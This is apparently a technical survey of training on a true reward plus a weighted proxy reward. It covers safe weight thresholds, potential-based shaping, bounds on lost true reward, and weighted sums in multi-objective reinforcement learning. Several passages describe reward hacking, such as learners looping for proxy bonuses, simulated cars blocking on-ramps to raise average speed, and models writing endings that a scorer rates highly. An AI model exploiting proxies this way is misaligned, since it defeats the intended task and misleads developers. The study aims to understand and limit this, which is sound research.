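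One of their cases amounts to a learner that makes n separate yes-or-no choices. In choice i, picking "yes" instead of "no" adds g_i to the true return and p_i to the proxy return. The blend reverses the right choice if g_i and p_i have opposite signs and w|p_i| is larger than |g_i|. The safe threshold for w is therefore the smallest |g_i|/|p_i| among the choices on which the two rewards disagree.

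If each g_i comes from a standard normal distribution and each p_i is 1 or −1, a small weight w reverses each choice with probability about 0.4w. At w = 0.01, the chance of at least one reversal is about 33% with 100 choices and 98% with 1,000. With n choices, the typical threshold is proportional to 1/n. Friedlander and colleagues prove bounds with this scaling, and the results of their numerical experiments, with 20 random objectives per setting, closely match it.

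A proxy that strongly affects a few choices is less likely to change the best policy than one that slightly affects all of them. With 100 choices again, setting p_1 to 10 and every other p_i to 0 keeps the sum of squares the same but lowers the chance of a reversal at w = 0.01 from 33% to 4%. These figures assume that the true reward is unrelated to the proxy. A useful proxy agrees with the true reward more often than an unrelated one does, which would raise the threshold.

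Training on a large set of mathematics problems has a similar structure. If a policy could treat each problem separately, the best policy for the blend would be best on every single problem, and the threshold for the whole set would be the lowest threshold of any problem in it. Adding problems could then only lower it. But if one problem out of 10,000 goes wrong, the true return falls by just 0.0001. So a weight far above the safe threshold may still be acceptable, and for a large training set it matters more how big the loss is than whether it is exactly zero. (A real neural network uses the same parameters for every problem, so errors on one can spread to others.)

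### A distant goal and a nearby loop

Factors other than the number of decisions can also make a threshold small. Suppose a goal that gives 1 unit of true reward is 50 steps from the starting point, and reaching it ends the episode. A loop next to the starting point gives 0.1 of proxy reward per step for as long as the learner stays in it. The route to the goal gives no proxy reward.

Going straight to the goal gives a true return of γ^50 and a proxy return of 0. Staying in the loop forever gives a true return of 0 and a proxy return of 0.1/(1 − γ). So

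safe threshold = γ^50(1 − γ)/0.1.

| Discount factor γ | Value of the goal at the start | Proxy return from looping forever | Safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.98 | 0.364 | 5 | 0.073 |
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 10 | 0.061 |
| 0.999 | 0.951 | 100 | 0.0095 |

At γ = 0.99, a weight of 0.07 makes the loop optimal, although each step in it then adds only 0.007 to the blended reward. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the goal more valuable, but the loop's total grows tenfold and the threshold falls to 0.0095. For γ close to 1, the threshold is roughly 10(1 − γ), so doubling the horizon roughly halves it. Very short horizons also narrow the range of safe weights, because the goal is so far away that discounting at γ = 0.9 leaves it with little value. The range is widest at about γ = 0.98.

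A learner could also loop for k steps before leaving for the goal, which would give up γ^50(1 − γ^k) of true return and gain 0.1(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) of proxy return. The ratio of loss to gain is the same for every k, so the best policy switches at the threshold from leaving at once to never leaving.

The threshold changes without discounting. Suppose γ = 1 and every episode ends after 1,000 steps. The learner can loop for 950 steps and still reach the goal in time, for a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 95. Staying in the loop to the end adds only 5 units of proxy return, so the threshold is 1/5 = 0.2, however long the episode is. Comparing permanent looping with the direct route would give 1/100, which is why the formula breaks ties in true return by proxy return. A learner that reaches the goal at the last moment loses no true return as long as it never misjudges the deadline.

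*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards that language models write for tasks with sparse rewards. It warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending, while a bonus given only once can't accumulate but may still change which path is best. The arithmetic supports this. If the loop is replaced with a single bonus of 0.1, collected at step 5 of a detour that delays the learner's arrival by 10 steps, the threshold at γ = 0.99 is about 0.61, ten times as high as with the loop.

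### Proxies that are safe at every weight

Some proxies have no threshold to worry about. Ng, Harada and Russell's repair for the circling bicycle, known as potential-based shaping, starts from a potential Φ, which is a score for each state. The proxy reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

P(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

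The sum telescopes because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, then the last term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The learner's actions don't affect the starting state, so every policy has the same proxy return. No policy can have a proxy return above P*, so the threshold is infinite.

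*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that even a wrong potential leaves the ordering of all policies unchanged, because every return shifts by the same constant. Multiplying Φ by w gives another potential, so this holds for any weight w. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes this kind of shaping to control the length of a language model's outputs, writes the weight explicitly and allows any value from zero upward.

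In the example with the distant goal, let Φ be minus the fraction of the route that remains, so it is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. A learner that walks to the goal collects a discounted total of 1 in shaping rewards. A learner that stands still at the start gets 1 − γ per step, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and over an endless episode its discounted total is also 1. Since the shaping totals are equal, only the true reward determines which behavior scores higher.

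Without the factor γ in front of Φ(s′), the proxy would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a learner could collect +1, −1, +1, −1, ... by stepping back and forth between a state with potential 0 and one with potential 1. Because each reward comes before the matching penalty, the discounted total would be 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.5 when γ is close to 1. With the factor, each round trip from the lower state adds exactly zero to the discounted total.

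Any proxy is safe in a given finite problem if its weight is small enough, whereas a potential-based proxy is safe at any weight in any environment. Ng and colleagues' result that no other kind of added reward carries this broader guarantee is therefore consistent with the positive thresholds above.

### What happens when the episode ends

If an episode ends after N steps, the discounted sum of the shaping terms includes γ^N Φ(s_N), which depends on where the learner ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where this changes the best policy. From a state with potential 0, the learner can move to either of two final states. One gives a true reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The other gives a true reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. At full weight, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner does best by choosing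 the state with no true reward whenever γ is above 10/99. The shaping term then acts like any other biased proxy, and at γ = 0.99 its weight must be below 100/980, or about 0.10, to leave the best policy unchanged.

Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends solves the problem. This includes states where a time limit cuts the episode off, but the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Omitting the shaping reward on the last move isn't enough, because the potential of the state before that move then remains in the episode's total reward.

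Suppose Φ is a scorer's estimate of the chance that a language model's partial solution will end in a correct answer. Let γ = 1, and suppose the estimate is 0.4 for the bare problem, 0.6 after one step and 0.9 after two. The steps earn 0.2 and 0.3, and the reward at the end of the solution must then be −0.9. The total is −0.4, whether the answer is right or wrong and however many steps the model adds. If developers leave out the final deduction, the total is the last score minus the first, and the model can gain by writing an ending that gets a high score.

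The training algorithm can also break shaping's guarantee or remove its benefit. All solutions in a GRPO group answer the same problem, so correct shaping adds the same constant to every solution's total reward, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping can then help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, rewards the change in a probe's outcome score between two points in a solution. *TACO* proves the invariance theorem but doesn't claim the guarantee for the whole method, because the probe only approximates the value of a state and GRPO normalizes the reward.

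*Length Value Model* states that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy are updated together. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the guarantee can still hold with a changing potential if each reward uses the new potential for the state the learner enters and the old one for the state it leaves, because the terms then cancel as before.

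Potential-based shaping can't change which policy is best, so it can only help by improving learning, and its effects on learning are limited. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the return from each action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the shaping rewards leads to the same updates as starting those estimates from the potential. For a basic method that adjusts the policy directly, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. A comparison on a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, found only marginal gains in learning speed, but the potential-based terms tolerated changes of scale much better than ordinary shaping rewards did.

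## How much true reward can a given weight and proxy error cost?

When w is above the safe threshold, the best policy for R + wP earns less true reward than the best policy for R. Calculating this loss exactly requires knowing every breakpoint below w, which developers can rarely find. Upper limits on the loss require less information. The simplest uses only the weight and two proxy returns, and others use a measure of how far the proxy departs from the true reward.

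### From proxy return gained to true return lost

Let π* be a policy with the best possible true return, and let π_w be a policy with the best return on the blend. On the blend, π_w does at least as well as π*:

J_R(π_w) + w·J_P(π_w) ≥ J_R(π*) + w·J_P(π*).

Rearranging gives the basic bound:

loss ≤ w × (J_P(π_w) − J_P(π*)).

A policy can be optimal for the blend only if its extra proxy return, multiplied by w, makes up for the true return it loses. In the three-policy example, A is truly best, with a true return of 10 and a proxy return of 2. C is optimal for the blend at w = 0.65, with a true return of 0 and a proxy return of 20. The bound there is 0.65 × 18 = 11.7, and the actual loss is 10. The difference of 1.7 is how much higher C scores than A on the blend. This difference grows with w, so the bound gets looser. At w = 10 the bound is 180, but the loss is still 10. The exact formula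 multiplies each jump in proxy return by the weight at which the jump happens, whereas the basic bound multiplies all of them by the current weight.

Training rarely finds π_w exactly. If the trained policy's blended return is within ε of the best, the same argument gives

loss ≤ w × (proxy return of the trained policy − J_P(π*)) + ε.

At w = 0.64, where B and C have nearly equal blended rewards, the bound is 2.56 for a run that ends at B and 11.56 for one that ends at C.

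The basic bound is useful when the proxy has a known range. Suppose each answer gets a true reward of 0 or 1 and a single proxy score between 0 and 1. The proxy returns of two policies can then differ by at most 1, so the loss is at most w. The mathematics experiment by Palandye and colleagues fits this description. At their lowest weight, 0.11, a perfectly trained model could lose at most about 11 percentage points of accuracy. At their other weights, 1 and 9, the bound allows any loss of accuracy. If a scorer adds the scores of twenty steps instead of averaging them, the limit becomes 20w.

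### Splitting the proxy into an aligned part and an error

The basic bound grows with w without end, even for a nearly perfect proxy. To give the proxy credit for agreeing with the true reward, write

P = cR + e, with c above 0.

Here cR is the aligned part and e is the error. The blend becomes (1 + wc)R + we. Dividing by 1 + wc doesn't change which policy is best, and it leaves

R + [w/(1 + wc)]·e.

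So a proxy at weight w has the same optimal policies as its error alone at the smaller weight w/(1 + wc). Applying the basic bound to this version gives

loss ≤ w/(1 + wc) × (J_e(π_w) − J_e(π*)),

where J_e is the expected discounted sum of e. With c = 1, the factor in front is 0.09 at w = 0.1, 0.5 at w = 1 and 0.9 at w = 9. As w grows, it levels off at 1/c, which is its value for training on the proxy alone. When c is 1, the factor equals α, the proxy's share in the form (1−α)R + αP.

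You can choose any c, because e includes whatever cR leaves out. If you put in the actual returns of π_w and π*, every c gives the same inequality as before, since the gap in J_e contains c times the loss. The split helps only if you can bound the error's return in advance for all policies. For example, if c = 1 and no two policies differ by more than 0.2 in their return on e, the loss is at most 0.1 at w = 1 and at most 0.2 at any weight.

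### Limiting the error step by step

One such limit uses the span of e, which is its largest value minus its smallest over all states and actions. In the worst case, π_w collects the largest error on every step and π* collects the smallest. The discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

loss ≤ w/(1 + wc) × span(e)/(1 − γ).

If episodes can end, the end counts as a state that the learner never leaves, the error is 0 on every later step, and the span includes that 0. Otherwise, a constant bonus per step would have a span of zero even though it favours longer episodes.

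Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, study the more general problem of designing a controller for an approximate model whose costs and transition probabilities may both be wrong. When only the costs are wrong, one of their bounds says the loss from any starting state is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the cost. They tighten this bound by multiplying the true cost by a positive constant and adding another constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged. For a blend, multiplying by 1 + w·c and adding the midpoint of w·e gives the span bound above.

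Subtracting a potential difference, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), from e can tighten the span bound further. As with potential-based shaping, this changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the gap in J_e between policies stays the same, but the span may shrink a lot.

The learner from the previous section can make a detour for a single bonus of 0.1, with γ = 0.99. The bonus is unrelated to the true reward, so we set c = 0 and count the whole proxy as error. The span is 0.1 and the bound is 0.1w/0.01 = 10w, as if the learner could collect the bonus on every step. We can tighten the bound with a potential Φ that is 0 before the learner collects the bonus and 0.1 in every state afterwards. The potential difference is 0.099 on the move that collects the bonus and −0.001 on every later move. Subtracting it from the proxy leaves an error of 0.001 on each of those moves and 0 on the earlier ones. The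 bound falls to 0.001w/0.01 = 0.1w, which is about what a single bonus of 0.1 can be worth.

Without more information about the problem, no bound can be much tighter than the span bound. Suppose there is one state with two actions, a and b, and γ is again 0.99. The true reward is 1 for a and 0.901 for b. The proxy gives 1 for a and 1.101 for b, so with c = 1 the error is 0 for a and 0.2 for b. At w = 1, the blend gives 2 for a and 2.002 for b. The optimal policy for the blend therefore takes b forever and loses 0.099 of true reward per step, or 9.9 in total. The bound is 0.5 × 0.2/0.01 = 10. The loss is below the bound only because b's error is slightly above 0.198, the value at which the two actions tie. Lowering the error toward 0.198 brings the bound as close to the loss as you like.

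### Why the worst case is usually too pessimistic

In the two-action problem, the learner can collect the largest error on every step. In other problems, many errors lie in states that a sensible policy never reaches. Bozkurt and colleagues give the example of a warehouse whose stock can range from −500 to 500, where negative numbers are unfilled orders. The approximate model has a holding cost of 3.8 per unit instead of 4, so its daily cost is off by 100 when there are 500 units in stock, but by only 0.4 when there are two. The best policy for the approximate model orders enough to bring the stock up to two units, and demand never exceeds ten a day, so after an initial period the stock stays between −8 and 2. Bozkurt and colleagues obtain a much tighter bound in that range by giving less weight to errors at extreme stock levels.

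Some proxies have no useful limit on their error. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes self-driving cars trained in a traffic simulator, where the true reward was minus the total commute time and the proxy was average speed. Cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely but left the vehicles behind them waiting indefinitely. Those commutes can become arbitrarily long, so a definition of a good proxy that requires its error to stay below some constant everywhere would exclude average speed, even though it is a reasonable proxy for ordinary human driving.

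The loss also depends on the direction of the error. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) bound the loss from picking the option with the highest estimated value. The loss is small if at least one good option isn't badly underestimated and no option is badly overestimated. The second condition is much harder to meet. For a blend, the estimated value of a policy is J_R plus w/(1 + wc) times J_e. An error that lowers the scores of bad policies causes no loss, but overestimating a single bad policy can cause a large one.

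*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds something similar for models that learn by gradient steps. An output whose proxy reward is below the model's initial average generally doesn't gain probability during training, so a wrong score for such an output is usually harmless unless the output is among the best by true reward.

Overestimating the reward for a few transitions can greatly reduce true return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generated three small random decision problems and added a bonus to only three transitions in each. The optimal policies for the altered rewards ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. The researchers chose the transitions and the size of the bonus to produce this result, so the test doesn't measure how often such errors occur.

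Two proxies with the same largest error can have different effects on the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies on the same small set of outputs, where each proxy's largest error is to overrate an output by 0.9. The first proxy favours bad outputs that the model rarely produces, and the second favours an output that is already common. As optimisation gets stronger, the true reward under the first proxy rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 before it falls, while under the second it falls from the start.

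Buckman and colleagues argue that the worst case is still common when the errors come from limited data. Most real tasks have a few good policies and an enormous number of bad ones, and the data provide little information about most of them, so some bad policy is likely to look excellent by chance. This argument seems right for proxies whose errors are scattered roughly at random. It is less convincing for a proxy with one simple bias, such as a preference for long solutions, because such a proxy has far fewer independent chances to overrate a terrible policy.

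Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, measured how well different distances between rewards predict loss. They generated random problems with 32 states and 4 actions, drew pairs of random rewards, and moved from one reward to the other in 16 equal steps. Each comparison was between a reward and a blend, with α = 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 1. For each comparison, they trained a policy on each of the two rewards, measured its loss under the other as a fraction of the range of returns, and averaged the two losses.

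Over 49,152 comparisons, the largest raw difference between the two rewards had a correlation of only 0.33 with this average loss. The correlation was 0.88 for the best distance measure, which subtracts a potential difference from each reward, rescales both rewards to the same size and adds up the remaining differences. Rescaling explains part of the improvement, because Skalse and colleagues had multiplied many of the rewards by random constants, which change the raw difference but not the best policy.

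They also prove that certain standardised distances bound the worst possible loss from above and below, up to constants that depend on the environment. A blend can still lose no true reward despite the lower bound. The distance between R and R + wP is positive at any positive weight if the two rewards rank some policies differently, but the true-reward loss is zero up to the safe threshold. Both can hold because the lower bound applies to some pair of policies that the rewards rank differently, and neither policy needs to be optimal.

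### How strongly the blend correlates with the true reward

Correlation describes average agreement, so a few extreme errors affect it less. Suppose that over some collection of situations R and P have the same standard deviation, which we can set to 1, and a correlation of r. The covariance of R with R + wP is 1 + wr, and the variance of the blend is 1 + 2wr + w². The blend's correlation with the true reward is therefore

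(1 + wr)/√(1 + 2wr + w²).

| Proxy weight w | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.934 | 0.978 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.837 | 0.949 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.701 | 0.908 |
| 9 | 0.110 | 0.487 | 0.835 |
| Proxy alone | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With r = 0.4 and w = 1, the blend has a correlation of 0.84 with the true reward. At the same weight, the correlation is still 0.71 with an unrelated proxy, because the blend includes R. If the standard deviations differ, w in the formula becomes w times the proxy's standard deviation divided by the true reward's.

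A high correlation doesn't by itself prevent a large loss. Suppose a model starts out choosing at random among 10,000 answers to a question. Half are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The proxy equals the true reward except on one wrong answer, which it scores at 10. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.98, and the blend's is 0.9994 at w = 0.2. But the blend gives 1.2 to each right answer and 2 to the overrated wrong one, so the best policy for the blend always gives that wrong answer and has a true return of 0.

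To get a guarantee from an average measure, we also need to know how far training moves the policy.

### What the angle between rewards guarantees

Karwowski and colleagues treat each reward as a vector with one entry per state-action pair. They discard the part of each vector that can't affect how policies compare, then measure the angle θ between the remaining parts. If θ is 0, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

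Suppose training moves from policy A to policy B, and all we know about the true reward is that its angle to the trained reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that B is certain to have at least as much true return as A exactly when

(trained return gained)/(distance between the two occupancy measures) ≥ sin θ × (length of the trained reward's vector).

The length of the vector is the fastest rate at which trained return could rise per unit of distance. So a move is safe if it raises trained return at a rate of at least sin θ times that maximum. Trained return tends to rise quickly at first and more slowly once the policy reaches the faces of the occupancy polytope. A developer could stop training when the rate drops below this threshold. If the rate only falls during training, stopping there gives the highest worst-case true return of any policy along the way. The result assumes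 finitely many states and actions, and the developer must know an upper bound on θ.

For a blend, the trained reward is R + wP. If the vectors for R and P have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is r, the formula in the last subsection gives the cosine of the angle between R and the blend. At r = 0.4, P is 66° from R, and a blend with w = 1 is 33° from R. Training on that blend is safe as long as the trained reward rises at 55% or more of the fastest possible rate. The threshold is 92% for the proxy alone and 9% for a blend with w = 0.1.

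The same geometry gives a limit on the loss:

loss ≤ sin θ × (length of R's vector) × (distance between the occupancy measures of π_w and π*).

This bound is weak in large problems. With a million state-action pairs and true rewards of about 1 or −1, the true reward vector's length is close to 1,000, and the distance between two occupancy measures can be as large as √2/(1 − γ). No policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ) anyway, so at that largest distance the bound is useful only if sin θ is below about 0.0015. At r = 0.4, this requires a weight below about 0.002. The angle counts every state-action pair equally, including the many that no reasonable policy visits.

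Karwowski and colleagues made proxies by mixing a true reward with growing shares of a second random reward, then trained on each mixture with increasing optimisation pressure. The environments included grid worlds, random decision problems and trees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell. Their stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the angle θ was small, as it is when the proxy has a small weight in the blend. If a developer underestimates θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

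### What correlation under a reference policy guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation r over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits, counting each pair in proportion to how often the policy visits it. The reference policy could be the model before training, or ordinary human driving in the traffic example. The two rewards can disagree by any amount on pairs the reference policy rarely or never visits.

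The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. For each state-action pair, the trained policy's visiting frequency is divided by the reference policy's. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the trained policy's visits, minus 1. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically. If the trained policy always gives one answer, which the reference policy gives with probability p, the divergence is 1/p − 1.

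Let G_R and G_P be the gains in true and proxy return over the reference policy. Measure each as a discounted average per step, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

G_R ≥ (1/r) × (G_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The proof starts by standardising both rewards and subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ², and rearranging this bound gives the theorem. The theorem assumes that r is positive and that the trained policy visits only state-action pairs that the reference policy also visits.

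The theorem also applies to a blend, with the blend in place of the proxy and the blend's correlation taken from the table. Suppose training doubles the probability of half the answers and drops the rest, so that χ² = 1. No reward's average can then rise by more than one standard deviation. With r = 0.4, training on the proxy alone is guaranteed to improve the true return only if the proxy return rises by more than 0.92 standard deviations. For a blend with w = 1, the threshold is 0.55. If the blend's return rises by 0.8, the true return must rise by at least 0.30. If the proxy return rises by 0.8 when training on the proxy alone, the theorem guarantees only that the true return falls by no more than 0.29.

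Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the result by working out the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation:

G_R ≥ r·G_P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G_P²).

Their bound guarantees an improvement in the same cases as the earlier bound, but the guaranteed improvement is larger. In the example, the guaranteed rise for the blend goes from 0.30 to 0.34, and the possible fall for the proxy alone shrinks from 0.29 to 0.23. Liu and colleagues note that the true reward could be arbitrarily bad outside the reference policy's reach without affecting the correlation, so no such guarantee is possible there.

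Both theorems hold for the model with 10,000 answers. The best policy for the blend always gives an answer that had a probability of 1/10,000, so χ² is 9,999. Although the blend's correlation is 0.9994, the theorems allow the true return to fall by one standard deviation, and it does fall that far, from 0.5 to 0.

These guarantees compare the trained policy with the reference policy, so to bound the true-reward loss we also need to know how far the reference policy falls short of the best policy. If it falls short by 0.50 standard deviations and the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.30, the loss is at most 0.20 standard deviations. If the reference policy is poor, most of the loss may remain even after a guaranteed improvement. The lack of a guarantee isn't evidence of harm, because Laidlaw and colleagues show that at any correlation between 0 and 1 there are problems where some policy improves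 on both rewards, yet the right-hand side of their theorem is never above zero.

### Which terms developers can measure

Developers know w and can easily measure the trained model's proxy return. They don't know the proxy return of the policy that maximizes true reward, but they can estimate it from good solutions written by experts. Suppose the experts' solutions are all correct and average 0.76 on a step score that runs from 0 to 1. At w = 0.1, the basic bound limits the true-reward loss to 0.1 × (1 − 0.76), or 2.4 percentage points. If the model could in principle write solutions like the experts' but gets only 62% of the answers right, most of its 38-point shortfall must come from imperfect training.

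Without such solutions, the optimisation error ε is the hardest term to measure, because it depends on the best blended return any policy could reach.

Estimating c or r requires a sample of cases in which both rewards are measured. With 1,000 independent cases, an estimated correlation of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.03. The sample may underestimate the span of the error, because training may lead to larger errors than any in the sample. Developers can limit the span by design, for instance by restricting the proxy to a fixed range.

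Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the chi-squared divergence by training a second network to distinguish the trained policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. For a language model, developers can also compare the probabilities that the two models give to each response. If training makes each token of a typical 200-token response 10% more likely, the whole response becomes 1.1^200, or about 190 million, times as likely, and the square root of the divergence is about 14,000. At a correlation of 0.84, the blended return would then have to rise by more than 7,000 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

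Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues estimated a closely related distance from samples for a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. A reward that differs from the true one only by a potential difference should have a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward that also gave some weight to a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, which could help a developer choose between proxies, but noise inflates them too much for use in a bound on the loss.

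## What do results on multi-objective reinforcement learning say about weighted sums?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies learners that receive several rewards at once. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, a reservoir's operators want hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and protection from floods, and no single policy is best for all three. Researchers usually combine such rewards in a weighted sum, and they know in detail which policies a weighted sum can and can't select. Only some of their criticisms of weighted sums apply to R + wP, because developers who train on it ultimately care only about the true reward.

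### Which policies a weight can select

One policy dominates another if its return is at least as high on both rewards and higher on one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Roijers and colleagues distinguish it from the convex hull, which in this field means the set of policies that have the highest weighted sum for at least one choice of weights. A convex coverage set can be smaller still, because it needs only one best policy for each choice of weights and can leave out others that tie.

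If both weights are positive, every policy on the convex hull is also on the Pareto front, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. But a policy on the Pareto front may not be on the convex hull. For example, suppose we add a fourth policy D, with returns (6, 9), to the three policies A (10, 2), B (9, 6) and C (0, 20), where the true return is listed first. Nothing dominates D, since A and B have lower proxy returns and C has a lower true return. D's blended return, 6 + 9w, is at least as high as B's only if w is at least 1, and at least as high as C's only if w is at most 6/11 (about 0.55). No weight satisfies both, so no weight selects D. D comes closest at w = 9/14, where B and C tie and its blended return is 1.07 lower than theirs.

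The Pareto front therefore contains all four policies, while the convex hull contains only A, B and C, which also form the convex coverage set. A fifth policy with returns (4.5, 13), halfway between B and C, would tie with both at w = 9/14. It would be on the hull, but a coverage set need not include it.

On a graph with the two returns as axes, D lies in a dent below the straight line from B to C. Points with the same blended return lie on a line whose slope depends on w. Maximising the blend moves this line outward to the last available point, which is never inside a dent for any w. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for this limit, which was already well known.

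People can have good reasons to want a policy that isn't optimal under any weight. In the mining example from Roijers and colleagues, the equipment can go to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, even if it isn't the most valuable site at any pair of mineral prices.

### Random mixtures fill the gaps

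The dent disappears if the learner can choose at random between B and C. If it picks B with probability 11/14 and C with probability 3/14 at the start of each episode, its average proxy return is 9, the same as D's, and its average true return is 99/14, or about 7.1, compared with 6 for D. Any mixture in which C's share is between 3/14 and 1/3 does at least as well as D on both rewards.

Roijers and colleagues point out that the policies in the mixture must be neighbours on the hull. For example, B has a proxy return of 6 and a true return of 9, while a mixture of A and C with the same proxy return has a true return of 7.8.

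Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the achievable returns form a convex shape, one with no dents, when policies may randomise their actions in each state but may not depend on the time or on past events. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that this shape was irregular. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, showed that it is a convex polytope, and *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) adds that deterministic policies can reach all of its corners.

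The set of achievable pairs of returns is convex because both returns are linear in the occupancy measure and the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope. Every policy on the Pareto front is therefore optimal for some weighted sum, provided that the learner can use stochastic policies.

One of Lu and colleagues' examples has two states and a γ of 0.5. Whatever the learner does, it is equally likely to be in either state at the next step. In the first state, one action gives rewards of (5, 1) and the other gives (1, 5). In the second state, the actions give (10, 1) and (5, 2). If the learner starts in the first state, the four deterministic policies have returns of (12.5, 2), (10, 2.5), (6.5, 8) and (4, 8.5). None of them dominates another.

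Suppose the first reward is the true one and the second is the proxy, and the true reward has a weight of 1. The optimal policy has returns (12.5, 2) when the proxy's weight is below 1, (6.5, 8) when it is between 1 and 5, and (4, 8.5) when it is above 5. The policy with returns (10, 2.5) is not optimal at any weight. But a learner can do better than that policy on both rewards, with returns of (10.1, 4.4), by taking the (5, 1) action 60% of the time in the first state and always taking the (10, 1) action in the second.

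### When the gaps come back

If only deterministic policies are allowed, the gaps can return, and Qiu and colleagues show that a weighted sum may then miss part of the Pareto front. There are sometimes good reasons to exclude randomized policies. For example, Roijers and colleagues suggest that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

A policy with a good average return can also do badly in some episodes. The mixture of B and C has an average true return of 7.1, but in about one episode in five it follows C and gets a true return of 0. Hayes and colleagues make a similar distinction for a commuter, who may want to balance cost and travel time on average over many journeys or within each one. Someone who needs every episode to go reasonably well might prefer D to the mixture, even though D's average is lower.

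A deterministic learner can sometimes fill a gap in the available trade-offs by varying its behaviour over time. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a one-state problem whose three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always taking the third action returns (10, 10), while alternating between the first two returns about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating is better on both rewards whenever γ is above 0.5.

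Gaps can also appear because the learner has only a few policies to choose from. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), which studies fairness in both actions and outcomes, gives an example with three deterministic rules. None dominates another, but weighted sums select only two of them.

A language model that samples its tokens is a stochastic policy, so in principle it can mix behaviours. If it always chooses the most probable token, it is deterministic, but developers could still train two models and randomly assign each prompt to one of them. This would produce the same kind of average as the mixture of B and C.

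According to Roijers and colleagues, finding the whole Pareto front is necessary only when people want a choice of policies, those policies must be deterministic, and a weighted sum may not capture people's preferences. If a weighted sum does capture them, or if stochastic policies are acceptable, a convex coverage set of deterministic policies is enough.

### Uneven spacing and sudden switches

Even when every good policy is optimal for some weight, finding that weight can be difficult. Das and Dennis examined why evenly spaced weights often don't produce evenly spaced results, even if the Pareto front has no dents. The weight determines the slope of the front at the selected point, and that slope may change slowly in one place and quickly in another.

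Suppose that the best true return available at a proxy return of p is 1 − p⁴, where p runs from 0 to 1. A weight of w on the proxy selects the point where true return falls at a rate of w per unit of proxy return, so 4p³ = w. To get proxy returns of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, developers would need weights of about 0, 0.06, 0.5, 1.7 and 4. Evenly spaced weights of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would instead give proxy returns of about 0, 0.63, 0.79, 0.91 and 1, leaving more than half of the range of proxy returns between the first two results.

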